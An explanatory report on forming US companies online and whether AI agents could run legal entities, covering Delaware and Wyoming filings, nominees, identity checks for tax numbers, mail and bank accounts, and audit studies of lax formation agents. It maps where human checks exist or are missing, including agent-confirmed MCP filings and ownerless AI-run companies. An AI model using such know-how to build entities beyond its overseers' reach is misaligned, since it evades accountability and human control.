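# Company formation services and legal entities controlled by AI agents

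## What can a company do for whoever controls it?

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It owns property, signs contracts and employs staff under its own name, and it is liable for its own debts. People form companies to pool money, to limit what they can lose and to let a business outlast its founders.

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions without a human approving each step. AI agents can now do much of the work of running a business, but they have no legal standing, so they cannot own property or be bound by contracts. A company can do both, and whoever controls it, human or otherwise, can use its legal powers. In many places, anyone can form a company online within days.

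### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds. Natural persons are human beings, who have the status because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law grants rights and duties. Companies are the most common example. Most other juridical persons, such as churches, governments and international bodies, are also groups of humans, but temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador have also acquired some form of legal personality.

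A legal person therefore need not be human, and Chesterman accepts that a state could make an AI system one if it chose. No state has done so, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Its closest example is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose rules and funds are run by software on a blockchain. The Marshall Islands and the US state of Wyoming both offer DAOs a legal form, but the legal person is the organisation, not the software. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Chesterman regards both as publicity stunts.

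Chesterman justifies giving legal personality to companies but not to software on the grounds that a company is a collection of people, whose decisions an investigator can trace back to somebody, whereas even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did. Personality for software might also help humans escape blame. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a registry that would tie each AI agent to a responsible legal person, put more weight on punishment. Nobody can jail an AI system, whereas a company acts through directors and officers who can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf.

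Both arguments assume that humans actually make the decisions inside the company. That is true of ordinary companies, but it would change if an AI agent were in charge. The point about having no money applies as much to a company without assets as to a car.

Courts have been reluctant to accept that software is already a separate legal person. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline did not want to honour a price that its customer-service chatbot had promised a passenger. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument remarkable, rejected it and held the airline responsible.

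### What a company can do that an AI agent cannot

A company is legally distinct from its owners, a principle lawyers call separate personality. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled the point for registered companies in *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. In Delaware, the US state whose company law many American businesses choose, the *Limited Liability Company Act* makes a limited liability company (LLC) "a separate legal entity" from the filing of its certificate of formation until the certificate is cancelled. An LLC is governed mainly by a private agreement among its owners, but it remains the same tenant, employer and debtor even if they die, quarrel or sell their stakes. Replacing the human manager or AI model that makes its decisions also leaves its contracts unchanged.

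Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives corporations, the more formal type of company, a long list of powers. A corporation can bring and defend lawsuits in its own name. It can buy, own, lease, mortgage and sell property of any kind, anywhere. It can also make contracts, borrow, lend, appoint and pay officers, set up pension plans for its employees, and manage other corporations.

A company can own property, make contracts, owe debts and sue, none of which an AI agent can do in its own name. An agent running a small online T-shirt printing shop might choose the printing machine, compare warehouses, draft the job advertisement and chase a supplier who sent the wrong cotton. But a legal person has to own the machine, owe the rent on the warehouse and owe the worker's wages, and only a legal person can sue the supplier for a refund. A bank account is also a contract, under which the bank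 owes its customer the balance, so the customer has to be someone to whom a bank can owe money. Delaware's list does not mention bank accounts by name, but a company's capacity to hold one follows from its powers to contract and to hold property.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that researchers already test whether AI agents can acquire resources for themselves, for instance by creating a Bitcoin wallet. Software that holds the key to such a wallet can in practice spend what is in it, but it has no legal claim to the money and could not sue to recover the coins if a thief took them.

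### Limited liability

Separate personality also protects the owners. Suppose someone puts $1,000 into a new LLC, and the company ends up owing $50,000 to a landlord and some suppliers, with only that $1,000 left in its account. The creditors can take the $1,000, but they can't take the owner's house, car or savings to cover the remaining $49,000, because that is the company's debt. If the owner had traded without a company, they would have owed the whole $50,000 personally.

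A company can give its owners limited liability, which means they normally lose only what they put in. Under the Delaware Code, this protection covers an LLC's managers as well as its owners, and it applies to debts "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise". The inclusion of tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence, matters a good deal because a supplier can ask a company with only $1,000 to pay in advance, but a cyclist hit by the company's delivery van had no chance to guard against its inability to pay.

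Limited liability has exceptions. It shields members and managers only from claims based on their position in the company, so a manager who personally defrauds a customer is liable for the fraud. Owners can also agree to pay the company's debts themselves, and a careful landlord will often want this personal guarantee before letting a warehouse to a company with $1,000. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable for the company's debts when someone uses the company to commit fraud or injustice.

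The $1,000 in the example is more than Delaware requires. A person can become the sole owner of an LLC there without contributing anything, and even without acquiring a share in its profits.

### Who does what

An LLC's owners are called members, and the person who runs it, who may also be a member, is called its manager. Under the Delaware Code, unless their agreement appoints a manager, the members run the company themselves, and whoever is entitled to more than half of the profits has control. Each member and each manager can commit the company to a contract unless the agreement says otherwise.

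A corporation has more layers. Shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which either manages the business or supervises those who do. Officers, such as a president or a secretary, carry out the board's decisions and sign documents. The company's own rules set their titles and duties. Employees work for wages and, as employees, neither own nor direct the company.

The Delaware Code requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. An LLC's members and managers need only be "persons", which the Code defines for this purpose to include partnerships, trusts, governments, corporations and other LLCs. Another company can therefore own and manage an LLC. The definition does not include software, so an AI agent cannot simply be appointed manager, but an LLC is still the likelier choice for anyone who wants as few humans as possible in charge.

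Three further roles concern what outsiders can find out. A registered agent is the person or firm that the public register names to receive lawsuits and official mail for the company. Every Delaware LLC must have one with an office in the state. Registered agents accept and forward documents, but the role gives them no say in the business.

A nominee is named as a company's owner, director or manager but acts on someone else's instructions. Delaware's definition of a person includes nominees, so a nominee can lawfully be a member of an LLC there. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the register names someone else. If a trader in Lisbon pays a lawyer in Delaware to appear as the manager of her LLC and follow her instructions, the lawyer is the nominee and she is the beneficial owner. Because a sole member need not contribute money or take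 profits, the person named on the papers may have no stake in the business.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes confusion here because computer scientists and lawyers gave it different meanings, and the registered agent adds another.

In computer science, a program is an agent if it perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve an objective. This definition depends only on what the program does. Kolt compares a copilot, a language model that writes something when asked, with an autopilot, an AI agent that plans the steps and carries them out.

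In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal. The standard American summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) sets out its elements of an agency relationship. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, and the agent's acts bind the principal when they are within the authority given. Lawyers act for clients in this way, and Kolt gives a director's relationship with the company as another example.

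Desai and Riedl illustrate authority with an errand. At 3 p.m., a boss hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss probably authorised this, because the test is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss had consented, and the job was urgent and the boss gave few instructions.

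If an AI agent runs the errand instead, the result for the courier may well be the same, but for a different legal reason. Software is not an agent in law because it is not a person, cannot legally consent and owes no duty of loyalty that a court could enforce. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Chesterman compares it to a pen, since a slip of the pen binds the writer. American statutes on electronic transactions already uphold contracts formed by software, without making the software a person.

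A registered agent is a person or firm with the narrow task of receiving documents for a company. A company would still need one even if an AI agent made all its business decisions.

### Three arrangements of control

How much of this law comes under strain depends on who owns the company and who decides what it does.

In the simplest arrangement, a human owns and directs the company and uses the AI agent as a tool. Desai and Riedl cite a business, built by one man and his brother, that *The New York Times* described in April 2026 as a $1.8 billion company. Its chief executive used AI tools to set up its website, produce advertisements and deal with customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors. Such errors raise familiar legal questions about whether a mistaken offer binds the company and who bears the loss, and a person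 is available to answer them.

In another arrangement, a human is named on the company's papers but an AI agent makes the decisions. Kolt discusses a test of AI, first proposed by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI is instructed to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. Imagine that someone forms an LLC, pays in the $100,000, gives an AI agent that instruction and the passwords, and stops supervising it. This is an AI-run company, meaning that an AI agent makes its business decisions, whoever owns it. Nothing in the register would distinguish it from the first kind. There is also no sharp line between the two, since an owner may check every order, one in a hundred, or none.

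The law fits this case less well. Delaware allows a member or manager to delegate any or all of the power to run an LLC, even irrevocably, but the statute refers to delegating to other "persons". A manager who hands the business to software looks more like someone using a very capable tool than someone appointing a deputy. It is then hard to say how far the manager is responsible for decisions that he or she neither made nor saw. The software's role also doesn't fit the usual idea of a nominee arrangement. A nominee normally takes instructions from another person, but here an investigator who looked behind the nominee might find only a program, and behind that whoever started it.

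In the last arrangement, no human owns or directs the company. Delaware law appears to leave little room for this, because an LLC must have at least one member and a member must be a person. But Blycha and colleagues cite Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2016 that an LLC's private agreement could give legal effect to an algorithm's outputs, so that software could direct the company without new legislation. They also cite Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2018 that algorithms working through such entities would be beyond the effective reach of regulation. Unlike in the other two arrangements, the first dispute is whether such a company can lawfully exist. If it can, a creditor or a court could pursue the company's own assets but would have no owner or manager to question, fine or imprison.

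## How is a company formed online, and where is a human being asked for?

In Delaware and Wyoming, two popular states for forming companies online, an LLC exists once the state accepts a short document and a fee of about $100. The owner does not have to prove their identity or be named in the document. Other institutions ask for a human being later, when the company needs a tax number, a bank account or a rented address for its mail.

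Suppose a woman in Ohio wants an LLC for an online T-shirt shop and asks an AI agent to do the paperwork. The agent can fill in nearly every form, but some steps need her name, her signature or her face on a video call.

### Filing with the state

She can form the company in any state, wherever she lives. If it does business in another state, it usually has to register there too. Delaware charges $200 to register an LLC formed elsewhere, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026). The company's name must be distinguishable from the others on the state's register, and the state checks this. She can reserve a name in Delaware for 120 days for $75, or file straight away without reserving one.

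The document that creates the company is called a certificate of formation in Delaware and articles of organization in Wyoming. Delaware's LLC Act requires the certificate to include the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. An "authorized person" has to sign it, but this can be another company. Wyoming also requires the company's main office and mailing addresses (*How to File the Wyoming LLC Articles of Organization*) and the registered agent's signed consent (Harbor Compliance, *Wyoming Articles of Organization*).

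Delaware's officials must accept a certificate that meets the legal requirements once they receive the fee. They do not assess the business or investigate its owner. The formation agent doola, which sets up companies in all 50 states, says in its *Formation API* that most platforms using its service can form companies without an identity check.

Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC. BizReport's *LLC Delaware Costs* (2026) gives ten business days as the usual wait, but customers can pay an extra $50 for 24-hour service, $100 for same-day service, $500 for two hours or $1,000 for one. Wyoming charges $100 plus a small card fee. LLC University's *Forming a Wyoming LLC* describes immediate approval online, while Harbor Compliance gives three to five business days.

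Delaware is more expensive than Wyoming in the years after formation. Each Delaware LLC owes a $300 tax by 1 June every year, according to ZenBusiness' *Delaware LLC Cost*. Wyoming charges at least $60 a year, and at the rate given in Bizee's *How to Form an LLC in Wyoming*, a company pays only that minimum until its assets in the state exceed $300,000.

### What the public can see

Neither state requires a new LLC to name its members (owners) or managers on the public record. In Delaware, the certificate lists the company's name, its registered office, its registered agent and whoever signed it. Anyone can buy a plain copy for $10 plus $2 for each page after the first. Delaware LLCs pay a yearly tax but don't file an annual report, so the public record may never contain more than it did at formation.

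Wyoming's record also includes the company's main office and mailing addresses, which appear in the articles, and a yearly report. The articles name an organizer, who signs and submits them but doesn't need a stake in the business. Northwest Registered Agent, a formation agent, promotes Wyoming to customers who want privacy and offers to appear as the organizer for $39 plus state fees. The addresses may not lead to the owner either, because the rules in doola's *Domain objects* let a customer have the registered agent supply the business and mailing addresses.

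A creditor of the T-shirt shop could therefore search either register without learning who owns it.

Entries in the register may also be false. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. The ring changed or invented records in the state's business registry, then opened accounts at about 30 financial institutions while posing as businesses that were owed payments. A bank learns little by checking an applicant's papers against the register if the applicant wrote the entry.

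### The registered agent and the operating agreement

Wyoming, like Delaware, requires every LLC to have a registered agent with an office in the state. The T-shirt seller could be her own agent if she had a Delaware address, but she is in Ohio, so she has to hire one. Stripe's *How to start your business*, a guide to the payments company's formation service, gives the price as $100 a year after the first year.

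The registered agent must have someone at the registered office during business hours to accept and forward documents. In Wyoming, a P.O. box alone does not qualify as the registered office.

Unlike the state, a commercial registered agent can turn a customer away. Delaware requires the company to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. The contact can be an employee with no control over the company, and the details don't go on the public register.

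A registered agent can also resign later. In Delaware, resigning without naming a successor costs $2. Under the state's LLC Act, the company then has 30 days to appoint a replacement before it loses its certificate of formation. An LLC therefore can't last long if no registered agent will serve it and it has nobody in the state to take on the role.

The operating agreement, a private agreement among the members, sets out who owns the company, who manages it and how the members share its profits. Nobody files it with the state, and no official reads it. Delaware even recognises an oral agreement. As sole member, the T-shirt seller would in effect be making an agreement with her own company, and formation services supply templates for this.

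### The federal tax number

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, identifies businesses by a nine-digit employer identification number (EIN), which it issues for free. Companies without employees often need one too, and the application form, SS-4, lists "banking purpose" as a reason for applying.

Form SS-4 is the first point in the formation process where a government asks which human being controls the company. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual. This is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, or who has "ultimate effective control" over it. They should be able in practice to direct the company and decide what happens to its money.

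The T-shirt seller fits this definition because she owns the company and can take its money back from the AI agent, even if she never does. If no human owned or controlled the company, nobody could truthfully complete that line. If a second company owned the LLC, the form would still need an individual's name.

The responsible party normally gives a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number. A foreigner who has neither and can't get one can write "foreign" instead, which leaves the IRS with less to check. Under IRS procedures, staff check whether the named person has died, but a match doesn't automatically block the application. Such checks can expose some false applications, but they don't establish that a living person with a valid number controls the company.

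An applicant with a home, office or principal place of business in the United States can apply for an EIN online and use it immediately. Applications take about four business days by fax and about four weeks by mail. Applicants with no US base can apply by phone, fax or mail, but not online.

If an LLC's application for an employer identification number (EIN) needs a signature, a responsible and authorised member or officer who knows the company's affairs must sign it. Someone else can submit the form and receive the number, but IRS procedures require a signed authorisation from the taxpayer. False information can lead to penalties, and the company has 60 days to report a new responsible party.

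The IRS also issues each responsible party at most one EIN per day, regardless of how they apply. An AI agent working for one person could perhaps file a hundred certificates of formation in an afternoon, but getting EINs for all the companies would take a hundred days if that person were the responsible party for each.

### An address for mail

The T-shirt seller can use her home as the business address. If she doesn't want to publish it, she might rent a virtual office, which provides a street address and someone to receive mail, but no dedicated room. Stripe tells its customers that the registered agent's address is not for general mail and that they should not list it as the company's address.

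The US Postal Service calls a business that receives mail for others a commercial mail receiving agency. It can be a mailbox shop, a coworking space or a virtual office. Alliance Virtual Offices' *Why do I need to fill out a PS Form 1583?* explains that its centres are such agencies, so each customer must complete the form before a centre can accept their mail.

USPS Form 1583, *Application for Delivery of Mail Through Agent*, requires two identity documents. One must be a government photo ID, such as a passport, and the other must confirm the applicant's home address, which can be a lease, a voter card or an insurance policy. A driver's licence can serve as either but not both. If the customer is a company, an officer signs and gives their title, and the form also includes the type of business and where it is registered.

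The applicant must sign, or confirm the signature, in front of the agency's staff or a US notary, in person or over live video. Some providers insist on a notary, including Harvard Business Services, a Delaware formation agent (*New Mail Forwarding Operating Procedures*). The agency uploads the signed form to a Postal Service database and keeps a copy that postal inspectors can examine at any time. The Postal Service may verify the documents and the address, and a false statement can lead to fines or imprisonment. USPS's *Policies, Procedures, and Forms Updates* also requires the agency's owner or manager to register with the local post office and show identification.

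Renting a mailbox for a company takes more proof of identity than forming the company. An AI agent can fill in Form 1583, but it has no passport, so a human officer has to appear before the witness. The form identifies only the person who signs for the company, who may not be its owner.

### The bank account

A bank decides for itself whether to accept the company as a customer, and it asks about the people behind it. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes an application through Meow, a financial technology company that provides accounts at Grasshopper Bank. Crawford gave his Social Security number, driver's licence and a selfie to Plaid, an identity-checking service. The bank's compliance staff then reviewed the company. According to Crawford, an unusual ownership structure or a past problem with a bank can lengthen this review.

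The account application has to wait for the EIN, which depends on the state accepting the filing. An error or delay at one step therefore holds up the steps after it.

| Step | Cost and time | Main information | Who checks it | Human being needed? | Filing or consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose state and name | $75 to reserve a name in Delaware (optional) | Proposed name | State compares it with the register | No | Filing |
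| Certificate or articles | Delaware: $110, about ten business days or faster for a fee. Wyoming: $100 plus card fee, immediate to five business days | Name and registered agent; in Wyoming also office and mailing addresses | State checks the form, not the owner's identity | Someone must sign, but a company can do so | Filing |
| Registered agent | $100 a year at Stripe after the first | Company's details; in Delaware also a contact person | The registered agent, to varying degrees | Yes in Delaware, as a contact only | Registered agent's consent |
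| Operating agreement | No state fee | Members, ownership shares, managers | Nobody outside the company | No: members can be companies | Members' agreement only |
| Tax number (EIN) | Free; immediate online, about four business days by fax, about four weeks by post | Company's details and responsible party | IRS | Yes, an individual who owns or controls the company | IRS must issue the number |
| Rented mail address | Varies by provider | Two identity documents and a home address | Mail agency or notary; sometimes USPS | Yes, in person or on live video | Mail agency's consent |
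| Bank account | Varies by bank | Company papers, EIN, owner's identity | Bank or a firm working for it | Yes, in the Meow process | Bank's consent |

### Nominees

A nominee service supplies a name to appear in place of the real owner's or manager's name. A nominee member typically signs a declaration that the ownership share belongs to the customer. A nominee manager or director often grants the customer a power of attorney to sign for the company directly. The customer pays a fee and usually promises to cover any of the nominee's losses.

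Using a nominee manager or director is legal in itself in Delaware, and people do it for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a home address private or hiding a purchase from competitors. An LLC's nominee manager can be another company, but a corporation's nominee director must be a human being.

In Delaware, directors also owe loyalty to the corporation, whatever they have privately arranged with the customer, and following the customer's orders does not excuse a breach. An LLC's managers owe similar duties unless the operating agreement reduces or removes them.

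Using a nominee is unlawful when the purpose is to commit fraud or to mislead an authority that has asked who is really in control. For example, the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* sets out the federal rule that a nominee can never be the responsible party and cannot sign Form SS-4, the application for an Employer Identification Number (EIN). An archived page from 2012, the IRS's *Responsible Parties and Nominees*, adds that a company formed through a nominee must identify its true responsible party before it applies for an EIN. A state's register can therefore lawfully show a nominee while the IRS's confidential records show the owner.

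### Platforms that combine the steps

Many founders use a single service instead of dealing with these offices one by one. Stripe's service, Atlas, charges $500 to form a Delaware company, apply for its EIN and provide a registered agent for the first year. The founder enters the company's name, business, address and officers, along with its owners and their shares. Atlas produces the documents from templates.

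Once the founder has signed, Stripe takes up to one business day to review the application. It expects the EIN one or two business days after formation if the founder has a Social Security number, a US company address and a US phone number. For other founders, it estimates 10 to 25 business days. The founder also completes Form 8821, which allows Stripe to ask the IRS about the EIN application.

Combining the steps saves time, but a human being is still required wherever one was before. It also adds another party that can refuse the business. Stripe does not serve every kind of business and refunds the fee if it cannot support one, whereas Delaware would have to accept the same company's certificate if it was in order.

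### Interfaces that software can call

Since 2026, some of these services have also let software place the order. In June, doola (2026) announced an application programming interface (API) that lets one program send requests to another. A business's program submits details about the customer and the company, and doola files with the state and obtains the EIN. The required details include the members' names and addresses and the legal name and address of a responsible party. Members can be companies, and a Social Security number is optional.

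The company doola also offers a version for AI agents, based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. According to doola, this version works with Claude, ChatGPT and others, and so far forms only Wyoming LLCs. The customer signs in and pays through a checkout link. The AI agent then submits the business description, addresses, members, responsible party and ownership shares in a fixed order.

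Before the final step, which it cannot reverse, the AI agent must show the customer a complete summary and wait for an explicit "submit". The agent then passes the approval to doola by including the setting "userConfirmed: true" in its own message. As doola describes the process, it relies on the agent to have asked. A human is involved again afterwards, when doola emails Forms SS-4 and 8821 to the responsible party to sign.

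doola called its product the only live one of its kind, but Meow had announced its own in April, as the Miami Herald reported. Crawford's account shows how few human steps the process can involve. He connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Meow and answered questions about the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. After he had passed the identity check on his phone, Claude filed the Delaware certificate, applied for the EIN and submitted the bank application. It later issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent an invoice to a friend of his.

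Crawford calls the identity check "the only human-touch step", which is a slight exaggeration, since he also signed in by email, answered questions about the source of the company's money and gave Claude the invoice details. He does not say how long the process took or whether he signed anything for the IRS. His article describes a single demonstration and was published on the website of the company selling the service, but it is still good evidence that software can carry an application from one institution to the next once a person has verified their identity.

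Other products advertise company formation directly to AI agents. Glama's *Agent Company MCP*, an entry in a directory of software tools, offers a $299 Wyoming company that an agent can pay for by itself in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. Corpo says its service is a test environment and makes no real filings.

According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*, ClawBank, a company that provides financial services to AI agents, said in May 2026 that its AI agent Manfred had formed a US company and obtained an EIN, and that this was the first such filing an AI had completed autonomously. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) points out that the application either named a human being as the responsible party, in which case Manfred was not the controller on record, or contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate. Manfred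 may well have completed the forms, but an EIN does not show that the IRS accepted software as the person in control.

Two owners forming the same kind of company in the same state may also face quite different identity checks, depending on which platform they use. doola does not check identity itself and leaves its business partners to add checks. Naive, which charges $249 and submits formations to doola, passes on the details of members who have gone through its own identity process. Clemta, another formation service with an API, takes a copy of the shareholder's passport and has a verification stage.

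## How well do formation agents check who stands behind a company?

Delaware and Wyoming accept a filing without asking who owns the company. The first business in a position to ask is often the formation agent that prepares the filing, but many agents don't. When researchers posing as customers emailed thousands of them around 2011, 22% of the replies required no identity document. A repeat ten years later gave slightly worse results.

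The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make sure their authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman on the first experiment, argues that in practice this depends on formation agents. Police powers stop at national borders, and the researchers knew of only one company registry, in Jersey, that held the names of beneficial owners. Their source on registries is *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 World Bank report on how corrupt people use companies to hide stolen assets. Investigators may therefore find that nobody recorded who the customer was if the formation agent didn't, and one agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

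Shell companies have no significant business of their own. Most serve legal purposes, such as holding shares in other companies, but some have been used in major corruption cases. Teodorin Obiang, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, used Californian shell companies to hold bank accounts and the title to a $35 million mansion in Malibu.

Even when a case reaches court, the person prosecutors can find may know very little. A later book by the same researchers, also called *Global Shell Games*, describes the GT Group, a New Zealand business that set up companies that were used to launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. A court convicted a woman named Lu Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crimes. The rest of what the group did was legal in New Zealand.

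### The first experiment

The researchers used Google to find 3,773 company formation businesses, nearly half of them in the United States. They sent 7,466 emails to these businesses, in 182 countries, under 21 invented identities. Each email came from a supposed consultant who wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and, in nearly every version, which identity documents he would need. If a reply ignored the question about documents, the researchers asked again.

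The emails differed in what they revealed about the customer, and the researchers randomly chose which version each formation agent received. They could therefore attribute differences in the answers to the emails rather than to the kind of business that received them.

A reply met the standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a notarised scan of a passport. About a quarter of replies did. Another quarter or so asked for something weaker, such as an uncertified copy, which is easier to fake, and 22% asked for nothing. In total, 48% of replies fell short of the standard. The rest were refusals.

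Formation agents did not reply to 49% of the emails in the international sample and 77% in the American one. To test whether they were avoiding a suspicious customer, the researchers wrote again under a new name to those who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the silence had little to do with caution.

### Suspicious customers

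The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. A second customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and said he worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile the researchers meant as an obvious sign of terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules or the IRS, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

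| Customer or message | No reply | Offer, no ID | Offer, weak ID | Offer, certified ID | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International: low risk | 44.9% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| International: corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| International: terrorism risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| International: extra payment | 49.9% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
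| US: low risk | 72.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| US: corruption risk | 78.2% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| US: terrorism risk | 82.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% |
| US: mention of the IRS | 79.9% | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% |

The procurement consultant was about as likely as the Swede to get a company without showing any ID. Findley and colleagues also say that formation agents who answered him were less likely to demand certified documents, but their figures give that claim little support. Fewer formation agents answered him, and among those in the international sample that did, 33% wanted certified documents, against 34% for the low-risk customer. They seem to have treated him like anyone else, although the FATF tells them to check such customers more closely.

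Fewer formation agents replied to the charity consultant, and offers that required no ID fell by more than a third internationally and by almost half in the United States. One business still offered to form his company anonymously for an extra $25.

Telling formation agents about the FATF's rules made almost no difference, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the main problem. Mentioning the IRS lowered the share of American offers that required no ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. When offered extra money, fewer formation agents asked for certified documents, but offers that required no ID did not become more common.

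### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

The researchers calculated how many formation agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without ID. The average was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. A later paper by three of the researchers and two others puts the figure for rich countries at around 10, which is still the lowest of the three.

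Formation agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas were among the strictest in the world about checking identity, while those in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States were among the least strict. The study attributes this to regulation, since some places license formation agents, require them to collect proof of identity and audit them. Several countries that regulate the business had near-perfect records. Poor countries did better than rich ones, so cost is unlikely to be what stops rich countries from regulating agents this way.

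*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 660 replies from the United States. Of these, 324 were refusals, 62 asked for some form of ID and 274 asked for none, so about four in five of the American businesses willing to take the customer asked for no proof of identity. Specialist incorporation services were much laxer than law firms, and Kenya was the only country where an untraceable company was easier to get than from one of these services. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst states.

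The United States did not license formation agents, so one that ignored the international standard was not necessarily breaking American law.

### Later experiments

The same researchers and their colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Formation agents offered to work without any ID in response to 10% of all emails, up from 8.7%, and requested certified documents in response to 5.6%, down from 9.7%. Counting only replies, agents asked for no ID in about 26%, up from 22%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%, so some formation agents may have become more careful about whom they served while others asked for less.

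Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the changes, because the second search for formation agents was more thorough and some businesses had closed in the meantime while others had opened. A safer conclusion is that ten years of new rules on company ownership brought no visible improvement. Findley and colleagues also compared 2010 laws with behaviour in the first experiment and found that places with stricter laws tended to have stricter formation agents. They call this relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The most important exception was the United States, where practice fell well short of the written rules.

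*Anonymous shell companies*, a 2017 article by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that formation agents in rich countries were less compliant than those elsewhere. It shares three authors and much of its design with the first experiment, so it adds little independent support. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, and the newest of it is five years old.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) also tested banks. For *Banking bad?*, they formed real shell companies and emailed the world's internationally connected banks to ask for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks hardly distinguished between them, and the amount of money on offer made little difference either.

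*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes the same project in more detail. The researchers formed 12 companies and wrote to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 formation agents and similar businesses. Inquiries with signs of terrorist financing got fewer replies and more refusals. But about a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers might have been enough. Formation agents were even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

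### One address in Wyoming

The researchers who tested formation agents never bought a company, but journalists and prosecutors have shown what can happen once companies exist, particularly at 30 North Gould Street in Sheridan, Wyoming. This single-storey building contains the local office of Registered Agents Inc., a national business that forms companies and serves as their registered agent. ICIJ's *Millions in COVID relief funds went to shadowy companies* (March 2025) counts more than 266,000 companies formed at the address between 2019 and 2024, over 40% of Wyoming's total.

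Prosecutors have charged some of the people behind these companies. Andrew Marnell pleaded guilty to bank fraud and money laundering after using shell companies to obtain nearly $9 million in pandemic loans for hundreds of employees who did not exist. One of his main companies was registered at the Sheridan address and received more than $1.3 million. Andre Shammas, who helped set up shell companies, including one at the same address, pleaded guilty in a scheme that obtained more than $5 million. A third man, Jared Dean Eakes, pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending when ICIJ published.

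These cases prove fraud by customers, not by Registered Agents, and ICIJ reports no charges against the business. Registered Agents told ICIJ that it has no extensive relationship with the companies it represents, works closely with law enforcement and drops customers when necessary. With hundreds of thousands of companies at one address, some will be run by criminals, and the number alone doesn't show how well anyone checked them.

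In 2024 the magazine *Wired* reported a more serious allegation from several former employees, that Registered Agents had put the names of invented people on company documents. Six such names appeared as officers of 887 businesses at the Sheridan address. Registered Agents called the claims "patently wrong". One of the names, Riley Park, was the only public representative listed in the first filing of the Alo Group, which later received $531,562 in pandemic loans to pay 36 employees. ICIJ could not establish whether the Alo Group was a real business, or whether the person named as its president in a later filing existed.

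If *Wired* is right, investigators could learn less from these names than from an ordinary nominee, because a nominee can tell them who gave the instructions.

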